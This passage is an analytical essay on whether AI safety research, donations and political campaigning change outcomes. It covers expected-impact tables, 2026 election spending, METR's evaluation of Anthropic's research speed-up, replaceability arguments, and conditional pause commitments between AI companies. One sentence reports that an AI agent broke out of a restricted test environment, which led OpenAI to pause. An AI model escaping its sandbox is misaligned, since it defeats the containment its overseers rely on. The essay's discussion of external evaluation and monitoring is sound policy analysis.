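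This depends on the company being willing to wait. If it would have released the system at 8 percent risk anyway, the same research halves the risk to the world. So the argument is strongest against research that developers need before they can release a system, and weakest where competition would make them release it regardless.

One reader of Hazem's article worries that work on making current models behave, which may be of little use for far more powerful ones, could crowd out more important research. Another says that people who exaggerate the value of their work encourage false hope, and that the only difficulty is making sure your effect is positive. This reader also thinks it is very hard to have no effect, which seems too strong, since many papers go unread. But if the reader is right, the futility argument is wrong, because your work matters and the danger is that it will do harm.

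Hazem suggested how to include this in the calculation: suppose that safety work has a 90 percent chance of reducing the risk and a 10 percent chance of increasing it by the same amount. The expected impact is then 90 percent of the benefit minus 10 percent of an equal harm, which leaves 80 percent of the original figure. Applied to the 150 lives, which are closer to 147 before rounding, this and some gloomier assumptions give:

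| Chance that the work helps | If the harm would be as large as the benefit | If the harm would be twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 118 lives saved | 103 lives saved |
| 75% | 74 lives saved | 37 lives saved |
| 60% | 29 lives saved | 29 lives lost |
| 50% | none | 74 lives lost |

Similarly, a vote loses half its expected value if the voter is only 75 percent sure which candidate is better. Raising the baseline risk to 25 percent multiplies every figure in the table by 33, including the losses, so a larger risk should not reassure someone who might be adding to it.

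The table treats the chance of doing harm as fixed, but people can often lower it by choosing their work carefully. One of the readers would advise against a career in AI safety unless you can explain why earlier safety work did harm and how you will avoid doing the same. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* recommends more funding for lobbying, advocacy and policy, and suggests that individuals consider moving to policy work. Rules that slow every developer equally avoid making a dangerous system just safe enough to release, although badly designed rules can also backfire.

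Sempere adds that past harm may not predict future harm. If early warnings about AI did damage by showing ambitious people how powerful it could become, another warning will do little further damage, because those people already know.

### What a donation buys

Impact List, a website that ranks philanthropists by the expected good their gifts do, puts the cost of reducing existential risk by one in a million through AI safety work at $1.2 million, according to a July 2026 comment on *Introducing Impact List*. With 8 billion people at stake, this is $150 per life. By that estimate, a $1,000 gift has about one chance in 1.2 billion of preventing the catastrophe, and saves between six and seven lives in expectation. The same gift to a charity that saves a life for $4,000 would save a quarter of a life.

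The site's creator says that the estimates rest mostly on research by large language models, which drew heavily on earlier work by effective altruists. It is a summary of other people's guesses, and it is worth checking against the student's formula. Suppose that a researcher like Hazem costs $100,000 a year, or $360,000 for 3.6 years, and that there is a 30 percent chance that nobody else would have paid for the post:

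| | Baseline risk 0.75% | Baseline risk 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reducing the risk by one in a million | $20 million | $590,000 |
| Cost per life saved | $2,400 | $73 |
| Cost per life saved, with a 25% chance of doing equal harm | $4,900 | $147 |

Impact List's figure is nearer the right-hand column. In the left-hand column, a donor who cares only about people now alive does about as well giving to GiveWell's charities as to AI safety, and can be much more confident of the result, because GiveWell's estimates draw on trials that compare people who received help with people who didn't. So whether AI safety is the better gift depends heavily on how likely you think the catastrophe is. Neither column supports the claim that a donation is futile.

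A calculation that puts one option far ahead also deserves more suspicion than one that puts it slightly ahead. If you compare many causes using rough guesses, the top one will often be the one where the guesses erred most in its favour. A sensible donor would therefore assume the true cost is higher than $73, though it would have to be more than fifty times as high to match $4,000.

An estimate by Sempere, published in July 2026 but written some years earlier, shows how uncertain the cost of reducing existential risk is. He guessed that the AI safety community had reduced the risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points, and compared this with the cost of everyone in it, which implies that a one-in-a-million reduction cost between $18,000 and $12.5 million. This is an average, so if returns diminish, further reductions would cost more. He also left out any harm the community may have done,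 and says it isn't clear whether its overall effect has been positive.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates what society as a whole should spend, which none of the figures above does. It uses the value of about $10 million that American government agencies put on a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per head. The paper then assumes that money could remove at most half the risk, and that spending a year's national output would achieve half of that reduction. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of national output every year for a decade, even without counting future generations.

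Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of national output, but it was zero in about a third of the simulations, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. Jones, like the student, assumed how effective the spending would be. Even so, Jones told Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of national output would be more than $310 billion a year, compared with $110 million for 1,100 workers at $100,000 each.

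That gap is why a single donor's money might do so much good. Under the formula's diminishing returns, a dollar does a tenth as much good once total effort is ten times larger. *AI safety philanthropic capital* models a scenario in which donors give AI safety about $6.84 billion a year, partly because Anthropic employees could become able to sell their shares and donate the proceeds. The model is not a forecast, and it depends on what private companies turn out to be worth. If money did arrive on that scale, each further reduction in risk would cost much more, and a small donor might do more good by funding something that large donors had overlooked.

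In a September 2025 comment on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Claire Zabel gives the pace of change in AI as one reason why AI safety has no equivalent of GiveWell's rankings. AI changes faster than global health, so estimates of what works need revising more often.

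## Small organizations and the claim that someone else will do it anyway

The estimates for researchers and donors spread the effect of the whole field smoothly over everyone in it. A small organization often aims at something narrower, such as a few votes in a legislature or one company's decision, where the outcome changes all at once. It may then have far more effect than its size suggests, or none. To find out which, we have to estimate what would have happened without it, and we can't check that estimate directly.

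### Three cases from 2026

In the US midterm elections of November 2026, campaign groups that wanted stricter rules for AI outspent the industry's own groups by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, according to Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*. Some of these groups had wealthy backers. Anthropic, for example, had given $40 million to a nonprofit in the Public First network. Of the candidates Gage names as supported by that network, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. Since the funders and the cause were the same, this suggests that party decided most of these races.

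The Democrats won by a wide margin that night. The next morning, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with as many as 261 seats in the House of Representatives, 43 more than they needed for a majority. If all four of Public First's Democrats had lost, the party would still have controlled the House.

Two other groups, which attack politicians they see as friends of the AI industry, could claim that all 11 of their targets lost. One senator was on both lists, so the 11 targets were ten people, and nine of them were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the Democratic wave. The wave doesn't explain why the tenth, a Democrat in California, lost, but one defeat is weak evidence that the money made the difference.

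The spending is more likely to have mattered in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. Hashim expected the Democrats to hold 56 seats, so an AI bill would need four Republicans. Two of the defeated targets, Jon Husted and Roger Marshall, were Republican senators. If both had kept their seats, the bill would need six. Public First's one successful Republican, Pete Ricketts, is also a senator. If a bill comes down to one or two votes in 2027, these groups may have decided the outcome, though all three races might well have ended the same way without them.

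Hashim also expects members of Congress to fear the industry's campaign groups less, because those groups did so badly. The wave might well have beaten them even without the safety groups. But a legislator who wrongly credits the safety groups with the result may still vote differently, so a group can gain influence from an outcome it didn't cause.

Local votes on data centers went against the industry in 40 of 41 cases. Hashim doubts that AI decided many people's votes except in some local races and measures like these. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly attributes the Democrats' wider success to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Because the industry lost almost every data center vote, campaigning for one more measure probably made little difference to whether it passed. But getting the measure onto the ballot may have been decisive,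 since otherwise there would have been no vote.

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, whom Anthropic did not pay. Over eleven weeks, that is about half a year of one person's work, or one part in 28,000 of the total effort in the student's career calculation.

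In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR could read, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR then estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

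Without METR, the public would almost certainly have had only the August wording, since outsiders couldn't see the private figures. But people already knew that AI research was getting faster, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said so in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR's finding matched what the companies had been saying, but reports that it moved many people towards expecting powerful AI sooner, so an outsider's confirmation evidently had some effect.

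METR very probably changed what the public knew in November, but it is much harder to say whether it changed any company's decisions. Anthropic later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but Amodei gives better security and alignment as the reason. Another evaluator might eventually have gained access, since Amodei promised in September to open the company to outside evaluators. METR's access also depended on Anthropic's consent, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

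### George's job

METR's work would have been worth less if another evaluator had been about to do the same. People more often use this reasoning to excuse harm. Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper, which includes the example of the bandits and the beans, also discusses a scientist who takes a job developing weapons because someone else will do it if he refuses.

Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973, which Venkatesh (2023) uses in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* to show what the expected-impact reply leaves out. George is a chemist who believes that nobody should develop chemical weapons. He can have a job developing them, and he learns that another scientist will take it if he doesn't. His work would have a large effect, but refusing wouldn't reduce the chance that someone does it, because the other scientist is certain to take the job. George's expected impact is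 therefore zero. Venkatesh calls this pre-emption, which is the extreme form of replaceability.

Williams used the case of George to attack the view that only outcomes matter. He argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. Philosophers who explain wrongdoing by complicity can likewise blame George for joining the project. Someone who cares only about outcomes has to ask whether a rival would do the same work.

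Venkatesh concedes in a footnote that George may not be sure of that. On the other side, the rival might pursue more dangerous research, and George may need the salary. Venkatesh suggests that these possibilities might cancel out, but they would have to be finely balanced. Suppose that George would do 100 units of harm and a keener rival would do 110, and leave the salary aside:

| Chance that a rival takes the job | Expected harm if George refuses | Effect of refusing |
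|---|---|---|
| 100% | 110 | 10 units more harm |
| 91% | 100 | none |
| 80% | 88 | 12 units less harm |
| 50% | 55 | 45 units less harm |

If George is certain that a rival would otherwise take the job, he does slightly better by taking it himself. If there is a one-in-five chance that the post would stay empty, he should refuse. The excuse therefore depends heavily on how likely the rival is to take the job, which George has a motive to overestimate. It is also weaker if finding the rival would take six months, because George's refusal would then delay the weapons.

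Pre-emption is common in markets. According to Venkatesh, when a law caps emissions and firms trade permits to emit, your cuts can leave permits for other firms to buy and use. Venkatesh also cites Iris Marion Young's account of the clothing industry, where a manufacturer that improves conditions for workers expects to lose orders to one that doesn't. Every manufacturer can truthfully say this, and the workers stay badly off.

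Some environmentalists respond by buying carbon permits and never using them, which prevents anyone else from emitting that carbon. A person who drives less, by contrast, may only be making room for another driver. When someone else would take your place, changing what they can do achieves more than stepping aside.

### "Someone else will build it"

Amodei gives a version of George's argument for building AI that might be dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that not building it would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He makes a fuller case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Many developers can build powerful AI, so much depends on how they build it. A careful company can publish safety methods that others adopt, attract the best people and inform the public about the risks. Amodei thinks such a company can make the total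 risk lower than if it didn't exist.

This is stronger than George's argument, because George only replaces a worse chemist, whereas Anthropic is supposed to make its rivals better too. For example, when candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Turning down a job can therefore change the employer even if someone else takes it, if the candidate explains why. The evidence is Amodei's own recollection, though, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

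One objection to the claim that someone else will do it anyway is that a replacement takes time. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that American companies at the frontier are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a race. He also believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. If weeks and months matter that much, a leading company that stopped would make a difference even if a rival caught up three months later.

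Amodei's figures also show that if one American company stops, another reaches the same point within a few months, but if all of them stop, it takes 6 to 12 months for anyone else to get there. So "someone else will build it" can be nearly true of each company and much less true of the group.

A company also influences the rivals it points to. Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A company that has helped its rivals move faster can't treat their present speed as what would have happened anyway. To know whether Anthropic has lowered the risk, we would have to compare its influence on other companies' safety with its influence on their pace, and nobody has measured either. Amodei says the record supports the strategy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains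 that Amodei asserts, more than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Other critics question the motive. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, that regulation shapes what companies find profitable, and that Anthropic is currently winning the race it warns about. Such a company has a strong incentive to believe that stopping would be useless, much like the experimental subjects who judged cooperation less effective when it cost them more. The belief may still be true, but a less careful company could make the same argument, so the argument alone can't show that any particular company should build AI.

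An engineer at one of these companies is in a position closer to George's. The company has many applicants, and if one turns down the job another will probably take it, perhaps a slightly less able one. But an engineer who stays for this reason has to consider what they can do that their replacement wouldn't. They can sign a public warning, for example, or refuse to hide a problem. In July 2026, 1,171 AI company staff signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Someone hired in place of one of those signers might not have signed.

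### "We will stop if the others do"

The signatories write that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, comments that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that everyone must coordinate to slow the race. Each company may be right that the others would carry on if it stopped, but if they all continue for that reason, they keep racing even if all would prefer to slow down.

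A conditional commitment is a promise to stop if the others do. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and called on the company to stop. That same month, Michaël Trazzi, on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London, asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other major developers did. Anthropic could reply to Reichstadter that its rivals would carry on anyway. That reply doesn't work against Trazzi's demand, because the promise would take effect only when the rivals had stopped.

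A company that believes its rivals will never stop loses little by promising to stop if they do. It expects never to have to keep the promise, and making it may encourage the others. If a company refuses, either it thinks the others might agree after all, or it would want to continue even if they did. Amodei openly calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, citing the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Someone who disagrees with him has to argue about the benefits and the risk, because the claim that others would build AI anyway is only part of his case.

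Promises of this kind can fail even when everyone is sincere. If two companies each say "I will stop if you do", both can keep their word while carrying on forever, each waiting for the other. They need something to trigger the agreement. The charity with the plane could solve the same problem by collecting pledges and charging donors only if at least 60 people sign up, so that nobody loses $100 on a plane that never flies. Companies could also agree that a limit takes effect on a certain date if every company on a list has signed.

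Suppose the list has five companies and the agreement needs all five. A single refusal would then prevent the agreement, so no company can still say that its choice makes no difference. The drawback is that the least cautious company can block it. If the agreement needs only four signatures, one refusal can't stop it, but the four have to accept that the fifth will carry on.

It also helps if each company knows that the others are willing. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the staff statement partly because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". An engineer who worries in private about the race can't tell whether rivals worry too. A public list of signatories that includes Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI shows that they do, although wanting the tools to slow down is very different from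 agreeing to slow down.

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, came closer to proposing joint action in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

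They also say that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future, and that every leading company should be willing to commit to the same. This promise is about an outcome, so a company can keep making it as long as it judges that people are still in control. It doesn't commit the company to stop on a certain date if certain others sign. Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that didn't comply. Without those details, no company can tell when the condition has been met.

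There are reasons both to doubt OpenAI's leaders and to take them seriously. Gage reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to the industry's campaign network, whose backers believe that regulation protects established companies and helps China. But according to Constantin, OpenAI said that it paused training and testing of its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a restricted test environment in September, and that the pause hurt its competitive position. Together with Anthropic's delay, this suggests that companies will slow down for some weeks even if their competitors don't, but neither pause shows that a company would give up its place in the race.

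The greatest risk for a company that keeps a conditional promise to stop is that its rivals only pretend to stop, so someone has to look inside the companies. Amodei considers evaluators with employee-level access the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are an early trial of the idea. If one person can establish roughly how fast a company is moving in half a year, a few dozen people could watch all the leading companies. But rivals would have to trust the evaluators' conclusions, since a company will want to hide most of the evidence from its competitors.

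Some forms of agreement between companies are also legally difficult, and Amodei says they would need government support. With a law, companies would not have to wait for one another as they would under conditional commitments, because it would bind every American company at once. None could lose its place to a less careful American rival, so a few votes in the Senate could matter a great deal. The law would not bind Chinese developers, but if they are 6 to 12 months behind, American companies could slow down together for some months before anyone overtook them. A longer slowdown would also need China's agreement, which Amodei treats as a separate step that may be much harder.
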